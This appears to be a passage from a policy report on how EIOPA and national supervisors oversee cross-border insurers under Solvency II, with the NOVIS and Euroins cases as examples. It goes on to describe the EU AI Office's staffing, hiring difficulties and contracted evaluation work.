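Article 246, which EIOPA reproduces online as *Supervision of the system of governance*, requires a group that calculates its capital from consolidated accounts to also explain its diversification benefit. Suppose the three insurers have separate capital requirements of €300 million, €110 million and €40 million, which total €450 million. The group's requirement might be only €380 million, because a hailstorm in Italy and a change in Irish life expectancy are unlikely to happen in the same year. BaFin needs to understand where the €70 million difference comes from.

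IVASS worries instead that the saving may not help the Italian subsidiary in a crisis. It helps only if money can move to the company that needs it, and the German parent has no general duty to rescue the subsidiary. A group can therefore look well capitalised to BaFin, the German supervisor, while the capital that Italian winegrowers depend on is in another country.

The legal basis for judging group governance is also vague. Article 246 applies the rules for single insurers to groups "mutatis mutandis", meaning with the necessary changes, without specifying those changes. According to a document on the Solvency II review reproduced by EU Monitor, such wording leaves a very wide margin for interpretation. A group supervisor may therefore have trouble enforcing its interpretation of the rules when it finds a group's governance inadequate.

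### One document for the whole group

Article 246 lets a group combine its own ORSA with those of its subsidiaries in a single document, if the group supervisor agrees. When BaFin is the group supervisor, it must consult the other members of the college before agreeing and take their views and reservations into account, but it does not need their consent. The group then sends the document to all the supervisors concerned at the same time.

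The option saves work and gives IVASS a direct view of the group's reasoning. However, a long report about German and Irish business may cover the Italian company in only a few pages. The subsidiary must still meet all the requirements for its own ORSA, so IVASS can object if those pages do not properly assess the hail risk. EIOPA's guidelines also allow a supervisor to ask for a translation of the part about the insurer it supervises.

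### Who sits in the college

BaFin chairs the group's college of supervisors. EIOPA's *Rights and duties of the group supervisor and the other supervisors*, an online copy of Article 248, lists the other members as EIOPA and the authorities of every member state where a subsidiary has its head office. IVASS and the Central Bank of Ireland are therefore full members.

ASF, the Portuguese insurance supervisor, may take part in the college if the branch is significant, but only to exchange information. Even a branch with half a million customers gives the local supervisor a smaller role than a subsidiary with ten thousand. The distinction means little to customers, but the law makes it because the host supervisor of a branch has no separate insurer to supervise.

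The supervisors coordinate their work through regular meetings, at least once a year, or by other suitable means. Smaller groups of members can handle some activities. Each college sets out its working methods in written coordination arrangements, which can also give extra tasks to a member or to EIOPA. If the members cannot agree on these arrangements, any of them can refer the matter to EIOPA, and the group supervisor must follow EIOPA's decision.

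Between meetings, the members exchange information on the group's main risks, large transactions between its companies and any breaches of capital requirements. They also share the main conclusions of their own reviews. EIOPA's *Consultation Paper on the proposal for revised Guidelines on exchange of information* (2025) adds a list of 23 indicators, such as the share of investments in government bonds and the ratio of claims and expenses to premiums. With these figures, IVASS can see that the parent's capital is falling even if nobody in Germany has warned it.

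Under *Directive 2009/138/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2009), the original text of Solvency II, the exchange becomes mandatory when a parent no longer meets the group capital requirement or may breach it within three months. The parent must tell the group supervisor, which then informs the college, and the college analyses the group's situation.

### What the college decides

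Supervisors mostly discuss the ORSA in the college, and each then uses its own powers. BaFin reaches its own conclusion on the group report, and IVASS does the same for the Italian company. The college does not vote on whether an ORSA is good enough.

A group internal model is different, because one model can set the capital requirements of companies in several countries. The parent applies to BaFin, which forwards the complete application to the other members of the college. Under Article 231, in the version on EIOPA's website, the supervisors concerned must do everything in their power to reach a joint decision within six months. If one of them refers the dispute to EIOPA in that period, BaFin must wait for any decision EIOPA takes and follow it. If nobody refers it and the six months pass without agreement, BaFin decides alone and the others must accept the result.

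The deadline favours the group supervisor. If IVASS thinks that the group's model underestimates hail, it must persuade BaFin or escalate the dispute before the deadline, because a later complaint will not reopen the decision. IVASS can still impose an add-on for the Italian company if the company's risks turn out to differ significantly from the model's assumptions and the company does not deal with the problem. In exceptional cases, IVASS can make the company return to the standard formula. Supervisors also do not always judge similar models alike.

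The supervisors also decide jointly whether a group with centralised risk management can use a special regime for its subsidiaries. On ordinary questions, a member can ask EIOPA for help if the group supervisor fails to carry out its tasks, or if other members do not cooperate as the law requires. That would apply if BaFin never reviewed the group ORSA, but it is much less clear that it would apply if BaFin had read the report carefully and IVASS simply thought BaFin was too lenient.

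### EIOPA's seat at the table

EIOPA belongs to every college but does not attend them all. It took part in 37 of 60 colleges in 2023. In 2024 it took part in 41 colleges in the EU and the wider European Economic Area (EIOPA, 2025). In 2025 it took part in 33 of 60, chosen according to risk, as well as seven colleges for bank-led financial conglomerates and seven for international groups from outside the area (EIOPA, 2026).

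That looks like a decline from 2024, though the categories may not match. If the 41 colleges in 2024 included some led by banks, attendance hardly changed. Either way, EIOPA did not attend a large minority of ordinary insurance colleges in 2025. Choosing colleges by risk is sensible for a small authority, but EIOPA's choice depends partly on what national supervisors have told it.

Attendance statistics also do not measure how much EIOPA contributed. They count an official who has read the group's figures and questions the group supervisor's conclusions the same as one who only listens to a presentation. EIOPA staff joined only three joint on-site inspections in 2025. EIOPA also took part in nine collaboration platforms, which deal with individual cross-border insurers, not groups.

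### Sharing the group ORSA from 2027

Until recently, EIOPA's guidelines on exchanging information in colleges did not specifically cover the group ORSA report. In the example, BaFin has the full report, while IVASS and the Central Bank of Ireland can expect to receive BaFin's conclusions about the group. They see the full report if the group uses the single-document option or if BaFin shares it. A supervisor that receives only the conclusions can ask about them but will struggle to spot what the group supervisor overlooked.

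EIOPA (2026) published revised guidelines on 20 April that include new provisions on sharing group ORSA reports within colleges, to improve the common understanding of each group's risks. The guidelines keep strict confidentiality safeguards and create no new reporting duties for insurers, because the reports already exist. They will replace the 2015 guidelines on 30 January 2027, according to EIOPA's *Final Report on revised Guidelines on the exchange of information* (2026).

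EIOPA approached the change cautiously in its 2025 consultation paper. It wrote in the introduction that supervisors should exchange the group ORSA systematically, but its proposed guideline stated only that they "may agree to exchange" it when they consider it relevant. Sharing could make sense, it suggested, for groups including those with a lot of business abroad, complex business models or close links to other financial institutions. EIOPA also expected the reports to help it prepare for college meetings.

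Under the proposed wording, a group supervisor could avoid sharing a report by declining to agree, and the supervisors that most need the report might not get it. Even a firmly worded guideline would not be binding. National supervisors must make every effort to comply with EIOPA's guidelines and tell it whether they intend to, but they can refuse if they give reasons. Still, a common expectation of sharing would give IVASS grounds to ask BaFin to explain a refusal.

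### One group, four supervisors

The invented group's four national supervisors have very different positions. The table covers the case where the group files separate ORSAs and the Portuguese branch is significant.

| Supervisor | ORSA reports it receives | Where it can object | What it can order |
|---|---|---|---|
| BaFin (Germany) | The parent's, which covers the branch, and the group's | Leads the joint decision on a group model | Measures against the parent and at group level |
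| IVASS (Italy) | The Italian subsidiary's, and the group's if BaFin shares it | Joint decision on a group model, with referral to EIOPA; consultation on a single document | Measures against the Italian subsidiary, including an add-on |
| Central Bank of Ireland | The Irish subsidiary's, and the group's if BaFin shares it | The same as IVASS | Measures against the Irish subsidiary, including an add-on |
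| ASF (Portugal) | None by right | Can raise concerns with BaFin and exchange information in the college | Mainly measures on how the branch sells insurance |

In a hypothetical case, claims from a July storm in the Italian valleys reduce the hail insurer's capital from €60 million to €30 million, which is €10 million below the legal requirement. IVASS demands a recovery plan, and the insurer replies that its German parent will provide €25 million.

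IVASS can reject the plan if it doubts the money will arrive. To judge that, it needs to know whether the parent can spare €25 million after a bad year and whether the Irish company is likely to need help too. The group ORSA should discuss both points, so IVASS can use it to test the promise against the group's own scenarios. If IVASS doesn't have the report, it has to rely on BaFin's summary and the indicators that the college exchanges.

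BaFin considers how the same payment would affect the parent. The money would strengthen the Italian company but weaken the parent, whose capital also supports the policies sold in Portugal. ASF can raise its concerns with the college, but BaFin, as the home supervisor, decides whether the parent can afford the payment.

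## What EIOPA can do when a national supervisor does not act

If Portugal's ASF thinks BaFin is wrong about the German parent, neither the ASF nor EIOPA can take over the case. Nearly all of EIOPA's powers apply to national supervisors rather than insurers. EIOPA can advise BaFin, recommend a particular step and publish BaFin's refusal, but until the end of January 2027 it has few ways to make a home supervisor act against an insurer.

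EIOPA (2025) assessed its own tools in a reply to a Commission consultation on capital markets. It was frank about the weak ones, though it was also arguing for stronger powers. The table lists the tools from softest to hardest. Its figures for platforms, recommendations and breach procedures go up to mid-2025.

| Tool | Who starts it | Who decides | Does it bind? | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion or supervisory statement | EIOPA | Board of Supervisors | No | Regular |
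| Guidelines | EIOPA | Board, by qualified majority | No, but supervisors must comply or explain | 294 under Solvency II before the planned cuts |
| Peer review | EIOPA | Board | No | Regular |
| Country visit | EIOPA | No vote | No | 12 in 2024, 10 in 2025 |
| Collaboration platform | EIOPA, alone or at a supervisor's request, or the supervisors by agreement | No vote | No | 27 since 2017 |
| Recommendation to a supervisor | EIOPA | Board, by qualified majority | No, but the supervisor must comply or explain | Two |
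| Breach-of-Union-law procedure | EIOPA, alone or on request | Board, then the Commission | EIOPA's recommendation does not | Two |
| Binding mediation in a platform | A home or host supervisor | Board | Yes | None yet; available from 30 January 2027 |

A qualified majority means 55% of the member states, representing 65% of the EU's population. Four countries can therefore block a guideline or recommendation if together they have more than 35% of the population. Most other Board decisions need only a simple majority.

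### Advice, reviews and visits

EIOPA can adopt an opinion more quickly than guidelines because no supervisor has to respond to an opinion. Supervisors must comply with guidelines or explain why they do not, which shows when a supervisor openly disagrees. This duty is less useful when a supervisor reports full compliance but applies the guidelines leniently, because EIOPA would have to examine individual cases to notice.

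EIOPA also answers questions about what the rules mean. Between November 2013 and April 2025 it dealt with 3,108 questions on insurance and pensions law, most of them about Solvency II. The answers help a supervisor that wants to apply a rule correctly, but they do little to make a reluctant one act.

In a peer review, a committee of EIOPA and national officials compares how authorities carry out a task in practice and recommends improvements to individual supervisors. EIOPA later checks whether they have made them. EIOPA (2024) published such a follow-up on cooperation between home and host supervisors. The original review examined a 2017 Board decision on how supervisors should exchange information about insurers that sell abroad. Its recommendations helped shape a revised version, EIOPA's *Decision on the collaboration of the insurance supervisory authorities*, which took effect in July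 2021.

A peer review can improve the shared rules, but changing how a single authority behaves is harder. EIOPA has acknowledged that supervisors do not always follow its recommendations, even when it publishes them. It has also agreed to speed up peer reviews by narrowing their scope, covering fewer authorities and recommending fewer actions.

On a country visit, EIOPA staff discuss methods and cases with a national authority at the authority's offices. EIOPA reported that only three of its ten visits in 2025 concerned insurers' finances, while six concerned the treatment of customers and one pensions. It makes about four financial visits a year on average, so it would need nearly seven years to visit every member state once, although it can go sooner to the authorities it is most worried about.

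EIOPA has one older power to intervene directly in the market. It can temporarily restrict the sale of certain investment products that insurers offer, but only after showing that national authorities have not dealt with the threat adequately. It has used this power once. It has also issued three public warnings. Such warnings must concern general market problems and cannot single out an insurer.

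### A platform for one insurer

When a cross-border insurer causes concern, EIOPA can set up a collaboration platform with the insurer's home and host supervisors. The supervisors can also create one themselves if they all agree. EIOPA set up 22 of the first 27 platforms, and the supervisors created the other five.

A platform brings together information that no single authority has in full. The home supervisor holds the insurer's accounts, capital figures and ORSA, while host supervisors see the complaints, the sales methods and the local cost of claims. If an insurer sells motor policies in Italy at half the usual price, the Italian authority will probably notice first, but only the home supervisor can tell whether the insurer has set aside enough money for future accidents.

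EIOPA finds platforms useful when supervisors cooperate, but if the home supervisor does not, the platform cannot overrule it by vote or enforce a recommendation. The home supervisor also holds the most important documents.

A host supervisor can itself act under Article 155 of Solvency II if an insurer breaks the rules in the host country and the home supervisor's measures are missing or inadequate. It can even stop the insurer from selling new policies there. According to EIOPA, hosts often fail to coordinate such measures, and more of them may resort to national bans to protect their own customers. A ban in Hungary does not protect buyers in Italy or change the insurer's finances.

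The home supervisor can restrict an insurer's business in several host countries with a single decision. On 10 June 2025 Bulgaria's supervisor barred the insurer DallBogg from taking on or extending business that it sold directly into other countries of the European Economic Area. The ban covered every class of insurance for an initial three months from 1 July, according to EIOPA's *Bulgarian insurance supervisor imposes temporary ban on some of the cross-border activities* (2025). To achieve the same effect, ten host supervisors would each have had to issue their own decision.

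### Recommendations and breaches of EU law

If persuasion fails, the Board can address a formal recommendation to a supervisor under Article 16 of the EIOPA Regulation. The supervisor must make every effort to comply and must report back within two months. If it refuses to comply, EIOPA publishes that fact.

Article 17 applies when a national supervisor may have broken EU law, for example by failing to use powers that Solvency II obliges it to use. EIOPA can open an investigation on its own initiative or at the request of others, including a national supervisor, the European Parliament and the Commission. It can then recommend what the supervisor should do to comply, and the supervisor has ten working days to explain how it plans to do so. If the supervisor still does not comply, the Commission can issue a formal opinion requiring it to act.

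In the final step of the procedure, EIOPA can order the insurer itself to comply, but only if the rule in question applies directly to insurers. Most of the duties in Solvency II do not, because it is a directive, which binds member states, and they then write the duties into national law. EIOPA therefore cannot use its strongest power for most of the rules that a failing insurer breaks.

The AI Act, by contrast, is a regulation that applies directly to providers of AI models, so the Commission can make demands of OpenAI without first persuading a national authority to make them.

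EIOPA called the breach procedure lengthy and complex. It said that in some cases the Board had agreed there were serious supervisory failings, but "certain providers continued to market products and collect premia". EIOPA did not name the providers.

### NOVIS

EIOPA took most of these steps in the case of the Slovak life insurer NOVIS. NOVIS started business in 2014, supervised by Slovakia's central bank, Národná banka Slovenska (NBS). It had branches in Austria, the Czech Republic and Germany and sold directly in seven more countries, including Hungary, Italy and Poland, according to XPRIMM's *SLOVAKIA*. EIOPA brought NBS and the host supervisors together in a platform.

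The dispute was about technical provisions, the money an insurer sets aside for future claims. An insurer that underestimates them appears to have more capital than it does. Suppose a company has assets of €100 million and provisions of €92 million, so it reports €8 million of capital. If its provisions should be €99 million, its real capital is €1 million. EIOPA concluded that NOVIS had underestimated its provisions and had therefore breached its capital requirements.

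On 30 July 2021 EIOPA recommended that NBS stop NOVIS from writing any new business in the European Economic Area at once if NOVIS was below the minimum capital requirement, the lower of the two legal limits. It also recommended that NBS withdraw NOVIS's licence without delay if the serious failings continued.

NBS replied that the conditions stated in the recommendation were not met at that point and that it was taking other steps towards the same aim. On 9 November EIOPA (2021) declared NBS non-compliant.

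According to an EU Reporter opinion piece critical of EIOPA, NBS defended its step-by-step approach as consistent with EU law, which leaves supervisors room for judgement. The argument has substance, because a supervisor that closes a life insurer too early may destroy value that customers could have kept and may have to defend the closure in court. But delay can also harm customers. If EIOPA's figures were right, every new customer was entrusting savings to a company with less capital than the law required.

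EIOPA then used the breach procedure and found on 17 May 2022 that NBS had failed to take the necessary corrective measures in a timely and proportionate way. By then it had identified problems with NOVIS's investments and governance as well as its provisions and capital. EIOPA gave NBS 45 days to establish whether NOVIS had complied with NBS's earlier decisions (EIOPA, 2022). NBS was then to secure the company's lasting recovery or, if appropriate, withdraw its licence.

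NBS announced an integrated supervisory strategy and began several new measures, according to the Commission statement carried by Wired-Gov. The Commission did not consider that enough. On 13 September 2022 it adopted a formal opinion requiring NBS to comply fully with Solvency II, as Agence Europe's *European Commission calls on Slovakia's supervisory authority to take action* reported. The opinion gave NBS four months to take final action, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Financial services*.

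The four months ran out in January 2023. NBS withdrew the licence on 1 June, according to EIOPA's *Národná banka Slovenska has withdrawn the authorisation from NOVIS* (2023). EIOPA had advised much the same outcome in its first recommendation in July 2021, and the platform had begun work before that. At some stage before the withdrawal, NBS had also banned NOVIS from new business until it met certain conditions. But it took 22 months of pressure from EIOPA and the European Commission after the first recommendation to get NBS to withdraw the licence.

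NOVIS called the withdrawal of its licence "incorrect" and the assessment of its solvency flawed, and it prepared to sue NBS, according to mallowstreet's *Slovakian insurer prepares lawsuit against regulator for revoking licence*. Dick Roche, a former Irish minister for Europe, argued that NOVIS was a convenient target for EIOPA, which wanted more power over cross-border sales. EIOPA has asked for such power, which gives it a motive to pursue a case like this one, but that motive does not explain why the Commission reached the same view of NBS or why NBS itself eventually closed the company.

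NOVIS also took EIOPA to court to annul a recommendation that EIOPA had made under the breach procedure, and the General Court ruled on the case by order in May 2025 (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Novis v EIOPA*, 2025). Separately, the appeal board that EIOPA shares with its sister authorities for banks and securities markets ordered EIOPA to reimburse the company's costs. The two sides disputed those costs until December 2025 (Mondo Visione, *ESAs' Joint Board Of Appeal Rules On Reimbursement Of Costs*). EIOPA can therefore spend years in disputes over the breach procedure, even though the procedure cannot itself stop an insurer from selling policies.

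After the withdrawal, NOVIS could only collect what others owed it and settle its liabilities. Its customers' losses depend on how much of their savings the remaining assets cover and on whether a national guarantee scheme protects them.

### Euroins Romania

Euroins Romania, a large seller of compulsory motor insurance, was a subsidiary of Euroins Insurance Group of Bulgaria. Romania's financial supervisor, which had licensed the insurer, wanted to close it, but Bulgaria's Financial Supervision Commission, the group supervisor, objected.

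The subsidiary's finances depended on a quota share treaty, under which a reinsurer takes a fixed share of an insurer's premiums and pays the same share of its claims. The insurer can then hold less capital, provided that the treaty really transfers the risk and that the reinsurer can pay. Much of the money had gone to the group's own reinsurer in Bulgaria, EIG Re, so the Romanian supervisor was trying to judge a company whose strength depended partly on another company abroad.

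*BoA decision Euroins Insurance Group AD* (2023), a ruling by the same appeal board, the ESAs' Joint Board of Appeal, sets out the official sequence of events. On 30 January 2023 the Romanian supervisor asked EIOPA for its view on the reinsurance treaty and on how the insurer calculated its liabilities. On 8 February the Bulgarian supervisor told EIOPA it was concerned about the Romanian supervisor's actions and proposed an external review.

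On 2 February, the Romanian supervisor reported a capital shortfall of about €400 million. The group accused officials in Bucharest of an organised attack. It had some reason to be surprised, because the same authority had reported a very different result three months earlier, as EU Reporter points out. Although the Bulgarian supervisor oversaw the group, it had received no notice of the Romanian inspection, according to KInsights' *Euroins woes in Romania* (2023).

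The Bulgarian supervisor vouched to EIOPA for the group's finances and for a new reinsurance contract, according to an opinion piece, Brussels Signal's *EU insurance regulation is not working, it needs an overhaul* (2024). The European Bank for Reconstruction and Development (EBRD), a public development bank, also supported the group. It had invested €30 million in the group and stood to lose if the subsidiary closed. The bank said that an actuarial expert had failed to confirm the €400 million gap, according to Romania Insider's *EBRD says no problem with Romanian subsidiary of Bulgarian insurer Euroins*.

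The Romanian supervisor withdrew the insurer's licence on 17 March 2023, 46 days after writing to EIOPA, and asked a court to declare the company bankrupt. Bulgaria's Financial Supervision Commission responded that it saw no resulting solvency or compliance problem in the group or its other companies.

EIOPA's view first became public through the press. Three weeks after the closure, Romania Insider's *EIOPA reportedly concludes Euroins Romania needs EUR 0.5 bln* (2023) cited sources who said Euroins Romania needed about €500 million to meet its capital requirement. EIOPA (2026) published its assessment on 20 March 2026, three years after the closure. The assessment estimates that the reserves for motor claims were €550 million to €581 million too low in September 2022, according to Insurance Business' *EIOPA report puts Euroins shortfall at up to €581 million*.

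That estimate supports the decision to close the insurer, but EIOPA based it on data that Euroins had reported to the Romanian supervisor. To remain impartial, EIOPA deliberately did not look at the supervisor's inspection report or adjustments. Its calculation is therefore a useful second opinion on the method, but any errors in the company's data would have carried over into the result.

Romania's guarantee fund, which insurers finance, pays the customers of a failed insurer up to a legal limit. Many accident victims could claim on the fund, and other insurers bore part of the cost. Drivers also had to buy compulsory cover again, because Romanian law ends an insurer's policies about three months after a court opens bankruptcy proceedings. A reserve gap of more than half a billion euros gives an idea of how large the claims on the fund could be.

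In January 2025 EIOPA also criticised the Bulgarian supervisor, in its second formal recommendation. EIOPA (2025) said the supervisor had checked a solvency simulation by an unnamed Bulgarian reinsurer too superficially, and asked it to revise how it verifies the solvency of insurers and groups. A little over three months later, on 25 April, EIOPA (2025) declared the supervisor fully compliant.

Of EIOPA's two formal recommendations, the one to Bulgaria succeeded and the one to Slovakia failed. Slovakia's task was harder. Bulgaria had to improve a procedure, whereas Slovakia had to stop a particular company's business and perhaps close it, which would lead to lawsuits and angry customers. Two cases are too few for a success rate, but they fit EIOPA's view that whether its tools work depends on how willing the home supervisor is to act.

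### New rules from 30 January 2027

A revision of Solvency II that EU legislators adopted in late 2024 addresses several of these problems, mainly for "significant" cross-border business. An insurer's business in a host country is significant if it brings in more than €15 million a year in premiums, before reinsurance. It also counts if the host supervisor considers it relevant to the local market, as the European Commission explains in its supplementary regulation.

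The second route matters because the threshold applies to each country separately. An insurer that collects €12 million in each of five host countries has €60 million of foreign business but stays below the threshold in each. In a small country, though, €12 million could be a third of the market for a particular type of policy. Under the new regulation, the host supervisor must consider the insurer's market share, how much of its business is in that country, and what would happen to customers if it got into trouble. Complaints and a lack of substitutes for the product can count as evidence, according to Mondaq's *European Commission Adopts New Solvency II Technical Standards*.

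Once business is significant, home and host supervisors must cooperate more closely on it. They must consider whether the insurer understands the risks of the host market, and the home supervisor must share what it learns about problems that could affect customers there. These duties would have given the Hungarian or Italian authority a firmer right to early warnings from NBS in the NOVIS case.

A host supervisor with serious concerns about such an insurer's finances will also be able to ask for a joint inspection, in which inspectors from the host and home supervisors can examine the insurer's files together. This would help most in disputes over technical provisions, because both sides could test the same calculation on the same data.

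Binding mediation is the largest change. From January, EIOPA will be able to settle disagreements between home and host supervisors in a collaboration platform, as it already can for some disputes in colleges. It can order a supervisor to take or refrain from a specific step, change or revoke a decision, or use a power the supervisor has under EU law.

If the rule had existed in 2021, a host supervisor could have taken the dispute over NOVIS to EIOPA as soon as the platform reached deadlock, and the Board could have ordered NBS to stop new sales. NBS might have contested the order in court, but it would have had to defend disobeying a binding decision, whereas in fact it only had to explain why it disagreed with a recommendation.

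EIOPA will also be able to publish insurers' names along with findings and measures from a platform's work. A customer in Italy could then learn, before buying a policy, that supervisors had doubts about a Slovak insurer. But a warning may also frighten customers into leaving and so weaken an insurer that might have recovered.

To prepare for the new rules, EIOPA's Board adopted a revised decision on cross-border collaboration on 1 October 2026, updating working arrangements that supervisors last revised in 2021. Legal 500's *EIOPA's 2027 Supervisory Reset* (2026) presents the decision, together with EIOPA's new work programme and supervisory priorities, as a description of how EIOPA expects supervision to operate from 2027. A Board decision can set out how authorities work together under the directive, but it cannot give EIOPA powers that the directive does not grant.

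### What EIOPA still cannot do

EIOPA welcomed the revision but said that it would not solve every enforcement problem. Binding mediation begins only when a supervisor asks for it, so EIOPA cannot impose a settlement without a request, however serious it considers the case. A host authority may hesitate to ask because it would be inviting its peers to overrule a colleague whose help it may need later.

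EIOPA also cannot start an inspection on its own initiative. It had proposed having this power when supervisors in a platform or college disagree, but only a few members of its Board were open to the idea. In EIOPA's view, publication is also limited because it works only if customers or supervisors react to what they read.

Under the breach procedure, EIOPA still cannot intervene until the Commission issues a formal opinion, a stage that NBS and EIOPA took more than a year to reach. EIOPA asked for the power to intervene earlier and, in exceptional cases, to make decisions directly about an insurer when a supervisor has ignored a recommendation. Most Board members preferred stronger tools to transferring supervision to EIOPA, but they disagreed about how the tools should work.

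A national supervisor may lack the legal means to act even if it wants to. National laws differ on when an authority can freeze an insurer's assets and which rules apply to a company that has lost its licence or gone into liquidation. An EIOPA order to use a power helps only if national law provides that power in a usable form.

EIOPA also has no powers under the directive that governs motor insurance. When a driver causes an accident abroad, a national bureau in the country of the accident handles the claim and recovers the money through the Green Card system, an arrangement between the bureaux of many countries. If the driver's insurer does not pay, other insurers may have to cover the cost. A majority of EIOPA's Board supported exchanging more information with the bureaux.

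Customers also depend on guarantee schemes, because better supervision will not prevent every insurer failure. Mondaq's *Insurance Union's Missing Third Pillar* reports that on 1 September 2026 EIOPA advised the Commission to set minimum common standards for these schemes but keep them national. By 29 January 2027, the day before the revised supervision rules begin to apply, the Commission must report on whether to propose common standards.

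## Staff, expertise and money

The AI Office had 145 staff in July 2026, according to a Commission official cited in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). About half of them worked in the two units that enforce the AI Act: 38 in the AI safety unit (A3) and 34 in the unit for regulation and compliance (A2). The other four units mostly promote AI or coordinate policy. *The European AI Office* (data.europa.eu) lists their fields as robotics, health, AI for societal good, and innovation.

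Other counts of the safety unit from the same summer are close to 38. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) gives 36 and tportal gives 37, while Virkkunen told the European Parliament in June that the unit had more than 40. The counts may treat assistants or seconded staff differently, but by any of them, at most about 40 people supervise the world's leading AI developers for the whole EU.

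On 31 July, AP reported that the EU was adding 38 people to the office to begin monitoring AI companies, separate from the 38 already in the safety unit. According to Soares, the Commission has proposed 38 new posts on top of the 145, subject to the EU's 2027 budget. The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) supports her account. The Commission invited applications until 8 September for about 40 contract jobs in A2 and A3, starting during 2027, and reserved the right to cancel the recruitment. These are probably the same posts that Soares describes. If the Commission fills 38, the office will have 183 staff, and its two enforcement units will grow from 72 to at most 110.

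The proposal is smaller than an earlier plan. Bertuzzi reported in *EU's AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations* (November 2025) that the office wanted 53 more people for its new tasks under the Omnibus. The Commission may have intended to fill the other 15 posts by moving staff from elsewhere.

The office has grown slowly even as its duties keep expanding. In early 2024 the Commission expected to need about 100 people, 20 of them transferred from its own departments, without counting on extra money from the EU's 2021–2027 budget, according to Euronews (2024). That May it announced that the office would start work in June with more than 140 people, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU's AI office to employ more than 140* (2024). A year after the launch, the figure given on data.europa.eu was "more than 100 experts". The office therefore began enforcing the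 Act with roughly the staff that the Commission had announced two years earlier.

### Pay and hiring

Pay is only part of the AI Office's difficulty in hiring. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*, from about September 2025, found that the Office advertised salaries of $55,000 to $120,000, on which EU staff pay little tax. This is good pay for an academic, but technical staff at leading AI companies can easily earn more than a million dollars a year.

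The contracts for the 2027 jobs are also short, starting at one year and lasting six at most. If a case takes two years to decide and two or three more in court, an investigator who joins it halfway through a six-year contract may have to leave before it ends. Jimmy Farrell of the policy organisation Pour Demain told Politico that the Commission needs to offer competitive salaries and secure contracts.

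Applicants to the AI Office must be EU citizens, know two EU languages and pass the EU's general selection tests. The citizenship rule excludes many people who already do this work in London or San Francisco. Siddhi Pal of the think tank Interface told Transformer that there are very few AI specialists with European nationality, and that those in demand often move to the United States or prefer cities such as Paris and London to Brussels. Recruitment takes several months, during which some candidates accept other jobs.

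The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, shows how much rules on pay and hiring matter. In August 2025 it had around 250 staff, about 90 of them technical. It can pay above normal civil service rates and hire people of nearly any nationality for many technical roles. It started with £100 million, more than double the €46.5 million that Transformer reports for the AI Office. At least two of the AI Office's staff moved there in 2025. But the institute has no law to enforce, so it can put nearly all its effort into research and testing, while the AI Office also needs lawyers and case managers.

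The AI Office has still recruited some strong specialists. According to Virkkunen's reply, reported by Agence Europe, most of the safety unit's staff have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. Simon Möller came from Google, and Friederike Grosse-Holz from the British institute. Wout Schellaert, who had tested models for OpenAI as a contractor, joined in early 2025 but has since left.

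The unit had no permanent head from mid-2024 to the end of 2025, so Lucilla Sioli, the head of the whole office, also ran the unit. In January 2026 the Commission appointed Matthieu Delescluse, an experienced official who had worked on telecoms policy, including roaming charges. He has a doctorate in neuroscience but no direct experience in AI safety. An administrator can run such a unit well if its specialists can get his attention, but he will depend on them when a company's engineers dispute a test result.

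### Contractors and the scientific panel

The office buys some of the expertise it lacks. In May 2025 it invited bids for €9 million of technical assistance, according to MLex's *Contract for systemic risks under AI Act issued by EU Commission* (2025). The tender notice, the European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Act*, divides the work into six lots. Five each cover one type of risk:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats
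- cyberattacks
- loss of control
- harmful manipulation
- wider effects on society

For each type, the contractor helps the office model how harm could occur and set thresholds for concern, then builds tests that only the Commission can see.

FAR.AI, a non-profit research organisation, leads the group that won the lot on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks, as it announced in *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026). Over three years, the group will develop risk scenarios and tests, check whether models can be made to help with CBRN weapons, and brief the Commission on new developments. Its members include SecureBio, which studies biological threats, and SaferAI, which works on AI risk management.

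The €9 million budget is modest, averaging €500,000 per lot per year if all six lots run for three years. The same few organisations supply several customers. SecureBio (2026) already had a contract for similar tests with the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and FAR.AI is also a subcontractor on the manipulation lot. Christoph describes the pool of evaluators qualified to assess the most advanced models as even thinner than the AI Office's own team. The rule that the Commission must check an expert's recent contracts with providers is likely to shrink it further.

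The scientific panel's 60 experts can also evaluate models for the Commission, but most have university jobs. If each gave ten days a year, the panel would supply 600 days, about as much as three full-time officials. The panel is mainly valuable because it lets the office use specialists in subjects such as virology or the security of model weights without employing them all year.

### Estimates of need

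Pour Demain recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030, according to Christoph. That figure covers model supervision alone, so it should be compared with the 72 people in A2 and A3, some of whom work on other parts of the Act, rather than with the office's total of 145. Even with all 38 new posts, the two units would be 50 people short of 160.

Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, argued in December 2024 that the two units needed at least 200 staff. According to *EU blir världens AI-polis*, a Swedish report by Dagens PS, supervising the most powerful models requires more than 150.

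All these estimates were made before the office had completed a case, so none could be based on experience of how long one takes. Some of the people calling for more resources have an interest in the outcome. SaferAI's policy lead, Chloé Touzet, told Soares that only about 35 people worked on enforcement and that they should concentrate on the few most capable developers. Her advice is sensible, but SaferAI is part of a group that the office pays.

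As a rough estimate, suppose 14 developers each have two models whose reports need an update every six months. The office would then receive 56 updates a year, more than one a week, in addition to the full reports on new models. Forty people could read that much, but they would struggle to read it closely, test some of the models themselves and run two contested investigations at the same time. Staffing and budget limits have already hampered enforcement, according to New York Times reporting summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026).

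### Who pays for insurance supervision

EIOPA has more staff than the AI Office. EIOPA's *Statement of revenue and expenditure for the 2025 financial year* (2025) provides for 148 established posts, 45 contract staff and 29 experts seconded from national authorities, or 222 people if EIOPA fills every position. National supervisors contribute €24.8 million to its budget and the EU contributes €15.0 million. EIOPA therefore depends financially as well as legally on the national supervisors it reviews, which pay more than 60% of these contributions.

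According to Legal 500, EIOPA says in its plans for 2027 to 2029 that its mandates have expanded without an equivalent increase in resources, and that it is postponing or dropping less important work. By its own figures, its planned staff rose only from 220 in 2024 to 222 in 2025, while it took on oversight of technology companies critical to the financial sector and prepared for new rules on failing insurers and the revised Solvency II. From January 2027 it will also have to handle any binding mediation that supervisors request.

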